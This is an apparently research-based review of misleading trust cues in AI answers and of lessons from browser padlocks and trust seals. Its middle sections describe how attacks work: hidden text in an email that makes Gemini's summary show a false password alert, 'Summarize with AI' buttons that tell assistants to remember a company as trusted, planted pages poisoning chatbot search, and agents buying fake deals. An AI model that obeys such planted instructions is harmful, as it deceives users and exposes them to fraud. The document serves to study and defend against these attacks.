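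The paper's title refers to another result, that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more persuasive, because the researchers measured how far each rating moved. Someone who already thinks a false headline is false can't move much further when an honest explanation confirms it, but a deceptive explanation can move their rating across most of the scale. Danry and colleagues suggest novelty and emotion as causes, but the starting points alone might explain the difference. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

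Belief in false headlines was about 0.35 points lower when the reasons in a deceptive explanation did not support its verdict than when they did. Participants in the Theta experiment also accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation contradicted itself. But this protects people only against careless attackers, because an attacker can build a logically valid argument on an invented fact. A high score on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect participants, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

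Even researchers can mistake a false explanation for an honest one. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), includes a separate trivia task. One example from that task labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, an explanation about matte black paint as honest, and one about bright orange paint as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. The mistake doesn't affect the results for headlines, but several people who checked these materials missed it, even though they had time to look things up.

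### How a planted page reaches an answer

An attacker needs some access to an AI system to control its explanations, but may need only a website to influence its sources. The attacker can publish a page and hope that a chatbot's web search finds it and the model uses it.

A BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, showed how little this can take by publishing an article on his own website that falsely called him a champion hot-dog eater. ChatGPT then repeated the claim to other users, as Landymore (2026) recalls in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. The demonstration was harmless, and it was easy because no one else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists. A false claim about an obscure subject may be the only one that a search finds, whereas one about a well-known drug would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages.

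A false claim looks more reliable in a chatbot's answer than on the planted page it came from. The reader sees it in the chatbot's usual even tone, perhaps alongside facts from reputable sources, with a citation at the end. The cited page seems to support the answer, and it seems to have passed some kind of check because the chatbot chose it.

Opening the link may not help a reader spot a false answer. Links helped in the Theta experiment because the linked pages often contradicted the wrong answer, but a planted page agrees with it because the answer came from that page. The reader would need to find a second source that doesn't depend on the planted page.

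People's preferences may make it easier for attackers to plant false information. Miroyan and colleagues found that voters favoured answers that cited blogs, technical forums and social media, where almost anyone can post. If developers train search chatbots on such votes, the chatbots may learn to use these sources more, although the study did not test this.

### Writing for machines

Website owners have long tried to rank higher in search results, and many now write pages for AI systems to cite. The best-known academic study of this, *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024) by Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, tested nine ways of rewriting a web page. Adding quotations, statistics or references worked best, increasing the page's share of the AI's answer by roughly 30 to 40% in relative terms. Repeating search keywords, an old trick for ordinary search engines, did little.

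Citations and statistics also earned the most trust from people in Fan and colleagues' experiment. If both findings hold, adding citations and statistics to a false page would get more of it into the answer and make the answer more believable.

Other research casts doubt on the first step. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models web pages that took opposite sides on disputed questions. The models' answers depended mainly on how relevant a page was to the question, and little on features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. The two studies measured different outcomes, so both may be right. A page can take up more of an answer without changing which side the answer takes. Both studies tested models that are now old.

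Marketing companies have run similar tests, with mixed results. The agency Fractl found that AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, a worst case rather than an average, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). When the researchers asked the same question twice, about half of the suggested brands changed, so a single recommendation is weak evidence that a company has passed any check.

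Some systems are much harder to fool than others. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test with an invented brand called Xarumei. In the first phase, the questions assumed false events, such as a defective product and a surge in Black Friday sales. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions and confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly, often pointing out that what the question described did not exist. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often refused to treat the brand as real. The false information in this phase came from the questions, so these results don't show how the systems would have handled false pages. Ahrefs sells marketing tools and Fractl sells marketing services, so both have a reason to make the subject seem urgent.

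Governments also publish false stories in bulk, and networks of pro-Kremlin sites were doing so before generative AI became popular. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test by journalists and researchers from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They asked popular chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025, and the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

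Competition may explain the difference between these stories and the hot-dog article. A false story about a war attracts fact-checks and news reports, which the search can also find. AI companies may also watch known propaganda sites more closely than a journalist's home page. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both suggest that planted pages are more dangerous on subjects that few people write about.

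### Fake shops in real answers

Shopping is one such subject, at least for small brands. In September 2026, Podqi, an anti-counterfeiting company, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands. *The Verge* reported the results in November. The fullest account, in Russian, is Antipov (2026), *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*.

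Podqi found risky sites in about 9% of 6,795 chatbot answers. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Podqi classified shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses as risky. It counted every mention of these sites, even if the chatbot warned against them.

Warnings were rare, however. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% told the shopper to avoid it. That is about 50 recommendations, 30 mentions without comment and 8 warnings per 1,000 answers. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its risky answers. If the three systems gave equal numbers of answers, the other two together warned in only about 3% of their risky answers.

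In one case, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the site's goods were authentic, which it had no way to verify. A reader could reasonably assume the claim had been checked, but it may have been just the kind of claim shops make about themselves.

Some of these answers were ordinary errors, not attacks. When asked about international delivery and regional shops, the chatbots gave risky sites 16% of the time, partly because they sometimes invented regional sites for brands that had none. Abandoned addresses are harmless until someone buys them. If a scammer buys one that chatbots still recommend, the same answer can then lead users to a fraudulent site.

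Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones, which would make sense if genuine pages crowd out false ones. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds of the test, both in September. That drop is probably too large to be sampling error, but Antipov gives no cause, and the rate may have changed since.

The test has other limits. Podqi wrote the questions itself and sells protection against the problem it measured. It did not record how many shoppers visited these sites or lost money. The reports give no comparable figure for ordinary search engines, which scammers can also manipulate, so the test can't show that asking a chatbot is riskier than searching. Landymore argues that chatbots are a particular concern because they present their responses as definitive and people tend to trust them uncritically.

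Ask Silver, a service that checks possible scams, found clearer evidence of criminal intent in June 2026. ChatGPT was showing fake sites as sources when users asked for shopping recommendations, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). The sites impersonated the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. They offered discounts of up to 80% and stole payment details, as Shah (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*. It is less clear how the sites got into ChatGPT's results. Ask Silver suggests that the scammers may have deliberately "poisoned" the results, but they could also have built the sites to catch people using ordinary search engines, and ChatGPT's search may have found them there.

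A cloned shop has much the same photographs and layout as the original and can show the same padlock in the browser. A chatbot's recommendation adds another surface trust cue before the shopper reaches the site.

Some people now let an AI agent do the buying, so the agent has to judge the site. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models did Christmas shopping. The agents fell for a plainly fake offer in 37% of 6,156 runs, and Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it. The shopper may not see the page at all, in which case even a careful reader would have no chance to notice that something was wrong.

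### Borrowed and imitation interfaces

An attacker can also put false text where people expect a trustworthy answer, without tampering with the model or its sources. Criminals have already done this with shared chats, which ChatGPT and Grok let users publish as web pages on the companies' own sites. In December 2025, the security company Huntress reported that people searching Google for ways to free up space on a Mac had found shared chats that looked like ordinary troubleshooting guides. Following the instructions installed a program that steals passwords. The same month, the security company Kaspersky described a similar attack in which a Google ad led to a shared chat that posed as an installation guide for OpenAI's web browser.

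People often learn to check a page's web address, and these pages pass that check because the address belongs to OpenAI or to Grok's developer. The chatbot did write the text, but the attacker chose the requests that produced it and decided what to publish. The reader takes the address as a sign that the company stands behind the advice, when it only shows who runs the website. Huntress discovered the method while investigating an infection, so it has worked at least once, but the reports don't establish how many people followed the instructions.

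Attackers can also plant false claims in email summaries. Many email programs can now summarise a message in a panel that belongs to the program, not the sender. In July 2025, Marco Figueroa of 0din, Mozilla's programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems, showed that a sender could influence the summary written by Google's Gemini. His test email contained text that Gemini would process but a human reader would not see. The summary then included a false warning that the user's password had been compromised, with a phone number to call.

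Many people would ignore the same warning in the email itself because it would look like an ordinary scam, but in the summary it seems to come from Google. Google said at the time that it had seen no evidence of anyone using this method in a real attack.

Marketers have used a related trick on real users. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When a visitor clicked one to get a summary, the button also sent their AI assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant obeyed, it could favour that company in recommendations long after the visit. This is less harmful than stealing a password, but harder to notice, because nothing in the later recommendations would reveal the cause.

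An attacker can also imitate the whole assistant. Some web browsers now have an AI assistant in a side panel. In October 2025, the security company SquareX demonstrated a malicious browser extension that covers this panel with an identical-looking one. The fake assistant can pass most questions to a real AI model and return its answers unchanged, altering only the few that matter to the attacker, such as instructions for installing software. A user who tests it with familiar questions will get good answers and may trust it more.

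SquareX did not report any victims, and the attack works only if the user first installs the extension, so it is harder to carry out than a shared chat, which needs only a visit to a web page. But it would defeat more of the user's checks, because the attacker controls the imitation panel's reply when the user asks whether an answer is safe. Someone suspicious of a shared chat can still ask the real chatbot the same question.

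## What did browser security indicators show about cues that can be copied?

Web browsers have long displayed security indicators, signs that show a security property. The best known is the padlock beside the web address, which dates from the 1990s. Banks and governments told people to look for it before typing in a password, but many people never looked, and most misunderstood what it meant. Fraudsters were eventually able to get the padlock for their own sites for free. Researchers studied these indicators for nearly two decades, far longer than anyone has studied citations or hedges in AI answers.

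### What the padlock certified

A browser shows the padlock when it connects to a site over HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic and checks the site's domain (its registered name, such as google.com). The site's owner first gets a certificate from a company called a certificate authority. An ordinary certificate only requires the owner to prove control of the domain, for instance by receiving an email sent to it. The browser then checks cryptographically that the site holds a valid certificate for the domain in the address bar.

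If the check succeeds, nobody on the network between the user and the site can read or alter the traffic. But Felt, Reeder and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016) that the site itself may still be malicious. A fraudster who registers bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of a w, can get a valid certificate for that name. The padlock is then accurate, because the victim does have a private connection to the fraudster's site.

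The browser padlock used to be better evidence that a site was honest. Felt and colleagues explain that the certificates required for a padlock were once too difficult to get for a typical phishing site, a fake copy of a real site that steals passwords. People who learned to trust the padlock at that time had some reason to.

### Did people look at it?

Whalen and Inkpen (2005), in *Gathering evidence*, used an eye tracker to record where people looked while they did ordinary tasks online. Most participants looked at the padlock, but they hardly ever clicked on it to find out more, and they stopped looking for security information once they had signed in. Whalen and Inkpen called the study preliminary and advised browser makers to keep the padlock because users had come to expect it.

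People can look at a security indicator without using it to judge a website. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 university students and staff 7 real websites and 12 fake ones, and told them to look out for fakes. The participants misjudged about 40% of the sites. The results for individual sites imply that they accepted 75% of the real sites and 47% of the fake ones, a difference of 28 percentage points.

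The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's home page, at an address with two v's in place of a w, which fooled 20 of the 22 participants. The page showed a picture of a padlock and the logo of Verisign, a certificate authority. The logo linked to a genuine Verisign page about the real bank's certificate. Six participants clicked on it and were reassured because they did not compare the address on Verisign's page with the one in their browser. Two participants mentioned the page's animated bear, one because it "would take a lot of effort to copy". That reasoning works for features that are hard to fake, but a fraudster can copy an animation as easily as text.

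Fifteen of the 22 participants said they never paid attention to the browser's own padlock, and some gave more weight to a padlock inside the page, where any designer can put one. The five who judged sites by their content alone got the five lowest scores. Appearance also counted against legitimate sites. Seventeen participants rejected a real page from the stockbroker E*Trade, which had a plain design for mobile phones and an unfamiliar address.

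### Logging in without the signs

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) had 67 customers of one bank do ordinary online banking tasks. Some used their own accounts, and others played the role of a customer, using a test account. Each time participants logged in, the researchers made the connection look less secure.

The researchers first removed the padlock and the "https" in the address. Next they removed the picture each customer had chosen, which the bank normally displayed above the password box. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it. Finally, they replaced the password page with a full-page warning that advised people to leave. The table leaves out people whose behaviour the researchers could not confirm.

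| What participants saw | Entered the password, everyone | Entered the password, people using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No personal picture either | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| A warning page | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The last column is the best guide to real behaviour, since people took more risks with a made-up account than with their own money. The rows are harder to compare because everyone saw the changes in the same order, and some participants may already have been suspicious by the time the warning appeared. Three people refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns, so the sample may also have left out the most cautious customers.

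At least one participant ignored the warning because the personal picture had appeared. Bank of America told its customers that it was safe to enter their passcode if they recognised their picture. This advice was wrong because an attacker who relays traffic between the customer and the bank can also display the picture.

### A stricter certificate that few people used

Certificate authorities responded to phishing with extended validation certificates, which they issue only after checking that the domain belongs to a registered company. This check can take weeks and costs more than the one for a standard certificate. Browsers marked sites with these certificates by showing a green address bar or the company's name.

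The extra check may have kept fraudsters out. Saltaformaggio and Konte (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse*, cite earlier research that found no association between domains with these certificates and phishing. Sectigo, which hosts the paper, sells certificates and so has an interest in the conclusion. But a security sign cannot protect people who don't use it, even if fraudsters rarely obtain it.

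In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) had 27 people judge whether 12 web pages were real or fake. One group saw a green address bar on real sites, another saw it after reading the browser's help file, and a third never saw it. The green bar did not help either group that saw it spot the fakes. Participants accepted fakes 63% of the time when the page contained a picture of a browser window with its own address bar and a padlock that opened false certificate details.

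People who had read the help file accepted more sites of both kinds. The file also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several participants expected every phishing page to trigger one, so they took the lack of a warning as a sign of safety and overlooked the missing green bar. With only about nine people in each group, some of these differences were barely significant or fell just short of significance.

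Laboratory studies can't show what people do when nobody has asked them to judge a website. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in Google's Chrome browser that could. It hid the company name indicator for 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who could see it, with millions of browsers in each group. Over two weeks, people without the indicator stayed on the pages as long, submitted as many forms and filled in saved credit card details as often as people with it. One of the 20 most popular sites received fewer visits from the group without the indicator, but that figure isn't adjusted for how much each group browsed overall.

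The experiment imitated a fake site that looked perfect except for the missing company name. If the address had also looked odd, the missing name might still have made someone check it more closely. In a separate survey, however, Thompson and colleagues changed the country code beside the company's name on a login page, and no more than 8% of any group mentioned it as strange. One person wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

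The stricter check did not always identify the right company either. Hunt describes a man who registered a company called Stripe Inc, the name of a well-known payments firm, and got a certificate that made the Safari browser display that name.

### Free certificates and the end of the padlock

Services such as Let's Encrypt began giving away ordinary certificates, which made the web more private but the padlock less informative. A news item on cur.at reported that 65% of the pages Firefox loaded in November 2017 used HTTPS, up from 45% at the end of 2016. It also cited an estimate by the security company PhishLabs that one in four phishing sites used HTTPS. The first figure measures page loads and the second measures sites, but together they suggest that the padlock still had some cue validity at that point.

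By 2023, Google was warning that most phishing sites had the browser padlock icon, according to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. Anyone who still accepted every site with a padlock would therefore have accepted most of the fakes.

Official advice was slow to catch up. Hunt recounts how the UK's advertising regulator banned a Barclays advertisement that told shoppers to look for a padlock and warned that without one "the website could be fake". The warning was only about sites without a padlock, but viewers could easily conclude that a site with one was genuine. In 2019, the FBI told the public not to trust a website just because it had a padlock.

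In 2022, three Google researchers, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, published the largest study of what people thought the padlock meant, *It builds trust with the customers*. They surveyed 1,880 US Chrome users and asked them to choose the padlock's meanings from a list. 11% chose only the secure connection, 59% chose it along with other meanings, such as that the site was safe for personal data, and 30% chose only other meanings. Most people knew that the padlock had something to do with the connection, but they believed it covered much more. The list may have encouraged some people to tick too many answers.

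Earlier in the survey, participants saw an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral settings symbol called the "tune" icon, or no icon.

| Icon beside the address | Would probably continue with the order | Mentioned the padlock or its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 23% |
| None | 50% | 26% |

The icon seems to have mattered only to people who thought about it. Among those who didn't mention the padlock, 63% would have continued when it was there and 61% when there was no icon. Among those who noticed it was missing, only 17% would have continued. About a quarter of people noticed it was missing, far more than in Schechter and colleagues' bank experiment, probably because they had just been asked in the survey to judge the shop's security.

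The survey then showed everyone Chrome's information panel, which said the connection was secure. Of the people who had noticed the missing padlock, 78% were now willing to continue. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues see this as a reason to put security information in a panel with room for explanation. But Chrome would show the same message for a fraudulent shop with a free certificate, so a longer explanation may only reassure people about the wrong thing. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when HTTPS indicators were visible.

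In 2023, Google announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with the tune icon on computers and Android phones, and remove the icon on iPhones. It cited its 2021 research, in which only 11% of participants correctly understood the padlock. Chrome continued to warn people about sites without encryption.

### Trust seals for sale

Some companies sell seals that certify a website's own conduct. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with these seals deserved more trust. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, gave each one a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs they offered to check for spyware.

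In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman found that among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after he allowed for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. But BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme, appeared to identify somewhat safer sites.

Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites have more to gain from a seal than honest sites, which can rely on their reputation. If the certifier checks little, dubious sites will therefore apply more often. The certifier also has a financial reason not to refuse sites, because the sites it certifies pay it. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. Using Bayes' rule, Edelman shows that a seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if its cue validity is positive, meaning that trustworthy sites are more likely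 to carry it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal had negative cue validity, so untrustworthy sites were more likely to carry it.

This seal survived, even though a worthless seal should disappear once people learn to ignore it. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly, so later, worse members benefit from the reputation built by the honest companies that joined first.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to get certified and that every certified site had to make changes first. A high rejection rate would not rule out Edelman's result, because that result depends on who applies. A better objection is that the seal concerned privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and harmful software. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that users treat the seal as a general sign of good conduct. The seal was a poor guide,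 but it was not proof of fraud, since nearly 95% of certified sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests.

### Do AI cues fail in the same ways?

Browser security indicators failed in four ways. People didn't notice when they were missing, read more into them than they meant, could not rely on them once dishonest sites got them cheaply, and mistook imitations in the page for real ones. These failures need different remedies. A larger padlock might have helped people notice when it was missing, but it would also have made phishing sites with a padlock more convincing.

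**Missing cues.** An answer often mixes cited and uncited sentences, and a reader has to notice the missing citations to become suspicious. None of the citation experiments described so far tested whether readers do. Readers may also take a lack of hedges as a sign that an answer is reliable, just as several people who had read the help file took the lack of a phishing warning as a sign of safety. A confidence label that appears on every answer, whether high or low, avoids this problem.

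Like the padlock, AI cues can be taken to mean more than they do. A working link shows that a page exists, but a reader may conclude that the page supports the claim, or even that experts agree with the claim. Warren and colleagues found similar misreadings of confidence percentages in their interviews, and the padlock survey suggests that such misunderstandings can be very common even with a sign people have seen for decades.

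Citations resemble the padlock after certificates became free, since false claims can carry them as easily as true ones. The main weakness of hedges is bad placement. An attacker has little reason to add them to a false claim, because they usually make people less willing to accept an answer. Confidence labels have a problem closer to that of Edelman's seals, since the company that sells the chatbot may also decide what counts as "high confidence", whereas TRUSTe was at least separate from the sites it certified.

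A chatbot can write "Verified" or "Confidence: 95%" in an answer, and it looks much like a label that the company's software added after a real check. Participants in Dhamija and colleagues' study had trouble telling the page from the browser around it, and a chat window gives readers even fewer boundaries to go by. An attacker can also copy the whole interface, as with the imitation browser sidebar. The Verisign logo on the fake bank page linked to a genuine page about something else, much like a citation that doesn't support its claim.

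Honest websites made it easier for fraudsters to imitate them. In *Reinforcing bad behaviour*, Stebila (2010) examined the login pages of 125 popular sites and found only five that avoided every misleading design he looked for. Of the 23 banks, 70% put pictures of padlocks in the page itself, which taught customers to look for a padlock where fraudsters could also put one. Chatbots that appeal to unnamed "research" in accurate answers may similarly teach users to trust a cue that can also appear in inaccurate ones.

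### Where the comparison breaks down

The browser draws the padlock in the address bar, and only if the website passes a cryptographic check. A language model writes its own hedges and, without web search, its own references. These cues are therefore closer to a picture of a padlock inside a web page than to the real one. Links from search software are a partial exception, because the software did find those pages.

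An equivalent check for AI answers would also be much harder to build. A computer can tell almost instantly whether a certificate is valid for a domain, but whether a page supports a medical claim can depend on wording, context and what other studies found. The padlock's check is nearly perfect, yet it doesn't protect people who misunderstand what it covers. People could misunderstand an AI label too, and the check behind it would also make errors.

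A browser company can block a phishing site for everyone once someone reports it. But a chatbot may give a wrong answer to only one person, in words that never appear again, so a list of known bad answers could not catch most errors.

Misleading trust cues are in one respect easier to address in AI answers than on phishing sites. Most wrong chatbot answers are not attacks, and the chatbot's developer can change how it cites and hedges. Browser makers had no such control over phishing sites, whose owners set out to deceive people and will adopt any cue that works.

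### Warnings instead of positive signs

Dhamija and colleagues, Thompson and colleagues, and Hunt all favour warning people about danger over reassuring them about safety. Warnings became the natural choice as certificates spread, because users learn little from a sign that appears on nearly every page and more from one that marks an exception. A warning also doesn't depend on people noticing that something is missing.

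Hunt adds that fraudsters can get or fake positive signs, but "nobody ever wants to show a negative indicator on a legitimate site". That is a good reason to expect negative indicators to be copied less, though attackers can fake warnings too, as the false alert in the Gemini email summary showed.

Jackson and colleagues' results support the use of warnings. Participants accepted sites with lookalike addresses 48% of the time without a warning and 11% of the time with one, and nobody accepted a site the browser had blocked. However, the size of the warnings' effect is uncertain because the sites with warnings imitated PayPal, which most participants had used, while those without imitated a bank none of them had heard of. Participants also knew they had to look for fakes.

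Outside such a task, many people ignore warnings. In Dhamija and colleagues' study, 15 of the 22 participants dismissed a certificate warning without reading it, and only one could explain what he had just decided. Stebila cites a study by Sunshine and colleagues in which about 30% of users ignored such warnings. Some of these warnings were about expired certificates, which an honest site can have through carelessness, so people may learn that continuing is usually harmless. Schechter and colleagues likewise expected people to become complacent about their warning page after seeing it often enough.

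Warnings can also arrive too late. Hunt describes a fake Spotify page that Chrome flagged within about 18 hours of the fraudster getting a certificate. Even with that fast response, anyone who visited earlier saw a padlock and no warning. If people learn to rely on warnings, the hours before one appears become more dangerous.

AI systems would probably produce many more false alarms. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and shows warnings at the rate the models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged, which was on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Out of 100 answers, about 5 wrong ones and 9 right ones would carry a warning, and 15 wrong ones would not. Nearly two thirds of the warnings would be false alarms. A user who checked every answer with a warning would usually find nothing wrong, and might reasonably stop checking.

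## Which designs help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

The best-supported designs show people the source's own words and let them decide whether the answer is right. In a large experiment at Google DeepMind, search results and quotations helped people judge doubtful sentences, but people who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict followed its wrong verdicts more often. Other designs have saved time or made people warier without clearly improving their judgement. None of these experiments deliberately copied a design's cues onto wrong answers, so predictions about how well the designs would work against such copying rest mostly on reasoning.

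### Higher trust, worse judgement

Suppose people see a chatbot's answers with no cue, with cue A or with cue B, and accept them at the rates below. The figures are invented. A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (percentage points) | Correct decisions if 85% of answers are right | Correct decisions if 50% are right |
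|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 80% | 60% | 20 | 74% | 60% |
| Cue A | 90% | 75% | 15 | 80% | 57.5% |
| Cue B | 78% | 35% | 43 | 76% | 71.5% |

If *p* is the share of answers that are right, and *R* and *W* are again the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, the share of correct decisions is

*pR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *W*).

Cue A makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong. When the chatbot is right 85% of the time, people make the most correct decisions with cue A, even though they are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they are with no cue. Cue B leads to more correct decisions than cue A when fewer than about 77% of the chatbot's answers are right.

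Even at 85%, the better cue depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Out of 100 answers, cue A leads people to accept about ten more right answers than cue B does, but also six more wrong ones. Cue A is therefore better if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but cue B is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) includes a cue close to cue A. Its 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But when the physician had been right and the model was wrong, a supporting citation cut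 the share who kept their own answer from 92% to 35%.

The researchers did not assign the supporting citations at random, so answers with and without them may have differed in other ways. The second comparison also rests on few cases, probably about 50, judging by the published margin of error. Still, reporting only the gain in accuracy would have hidden how often a cited wrong answer replaced a right one.

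### What a sound test needs

A sound test shows each of a set of right and wrong answers to some people with the cue and to others without it. The main result should be which answers people accept. It should also measure scepticism and verification separately, as Blanchard and colleagues recommend, for instance by recording which sources people open.

Participants also need to be able to decline to answer, because a test that forces a yes or no would hide any effect of AI advice on how often they decline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions about films and could always decline. People who could consult a language model almost never declined, even though its advice was usually wrong.

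The test should then add a mimicry condition, in which wrong answers carry a copy of the cue. For a link, the copy could point to a real page that doesn't support the claim. For a label that software adds after a check, the copy could be the word "Verified" typed by the model.

Suppose people accept 35% of wrong answers when cue B works as intended, but 80% of wrong answers that carry a copy of it. If a share *m* of the wrong answers carry copies, discrimination in percentage points is

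78 − [35(1 − *m*) + 80*m*] = 43 − 45*m*.

With no copies, this is the 43 points in the table. When about half of the wrong answers carry copies, it falls to 20, the same as with no cue. An ordinary experiment measures only the first figure, but a designer also needs to know how much copying the design can tolerate.

### Evidence beside each claim

A normal citation leaves the reader to search a whole document for the relevant passage. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds it for them. A language model first breaks each source paper into single claims. When someone asks a question, the model breaks the answer into claims too, and the system matches them to the papers' claims. A reader who clicks a claim in the answer sees the matching claim from the paper and the evidence for it. The system also shows in red any relevant claims that the answer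 left out, which ordinary citations don't reveal.

The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written texts about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that showed the source passage behind a sentence. Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with the simpler interface (4.22). But they edited the text about as much, scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it on a scale where 1 means no edits.

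PaperTrail may still have improved their judgement. Someone who checks a sentence and finds it correct will leave it alone, and the measure counts good and bad edits equally. The simpler interface was also hard to improve on, since it already showed the source's own words.

PaperTrail's drawbacks are clearer. It took about 90 seconds to answer a question, and participants rated it less usable (4.48 against 5.05). More than half mentioned a lack of time, and one wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each text, so a few slow answers could use up much of that time.

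Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which kinds of evidence help people judge whether single sentences from Gemini's answers are accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this work to separate groups of about 70 people, while one group worked without help. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right about 60% of the time.

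| What people saw | Correct when the assistant's verdict was right | Correct when its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations, but no verdict | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Only the version with search results and quotations helped people when the assistant was right without harming them when it was wrong. People who saw this version agreed with the assistant's hidden verdict in 79.3% of the cases where it was right and about 36% of those where it was wrong. The difference was 43 points, compared with 33 points for people who saw nothing. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, so much of the benefit probably came from having the relevant passage ready to read.

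Showing the assistant's arguments for opposite verdicts made no clear difference, so this experiment adds no support for two-sided explanations like those Palod and colleagues tested.

The benefit of quotations also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer improved judgements of the doubtful sentences. The full version, with a verdict and confidence score, now made people less accurate overall. A company that tested such a design only on new users could keep using it after it began making them less accurate.

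An attacker can game an evidence panel by planting a page with a clear passage for the system to quote. PaperTrail would have been hard to attack this way because the researchers had chosen its four papers in advance. On the open web, a designer could require passages from several publishers that don't rely on one another, so that an attacker would have to plant or corrupt more than one page.

Another weakness of PaperTrail is that Gemini wrote the answers and also did the extraction and matching. If Gemini misread a paper when writing an answer, it might repeat the mistake when checking. Using a different company's model for the matching would make shared errors less likely, although models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

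### Checks by software outside the model

Ordinary software can check some properties of a citation more reliably than a language model can. The simplest is whether a link works. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a free link checker called urlhealth, dead links fell by a factor of 6 to 79, depending on how well each model used the tool.

It is harder to tell whether a dead link was invented. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats a dead link with no archived copy as probably, but not certainly, invented, and puts links the software can't classify in a separate group.

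References without links need a different check. The software in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) splits each reference into its title, authors, year and other parts, then looks for a match in two large databases of research papers. The references it leaves unresolved include both real papers with incomplete records and invented ones that partly resemble a real paper. Labeling all unresolved references as false would therefore mislabel some real papers.

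Software can also check whether a quotation appears in its source. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging how new a research paper's ideas are, compares the words of the quotation with those of the source. If *M* words match and the two texts contain *T* words in total, their similarity is

2*M*/*T*.

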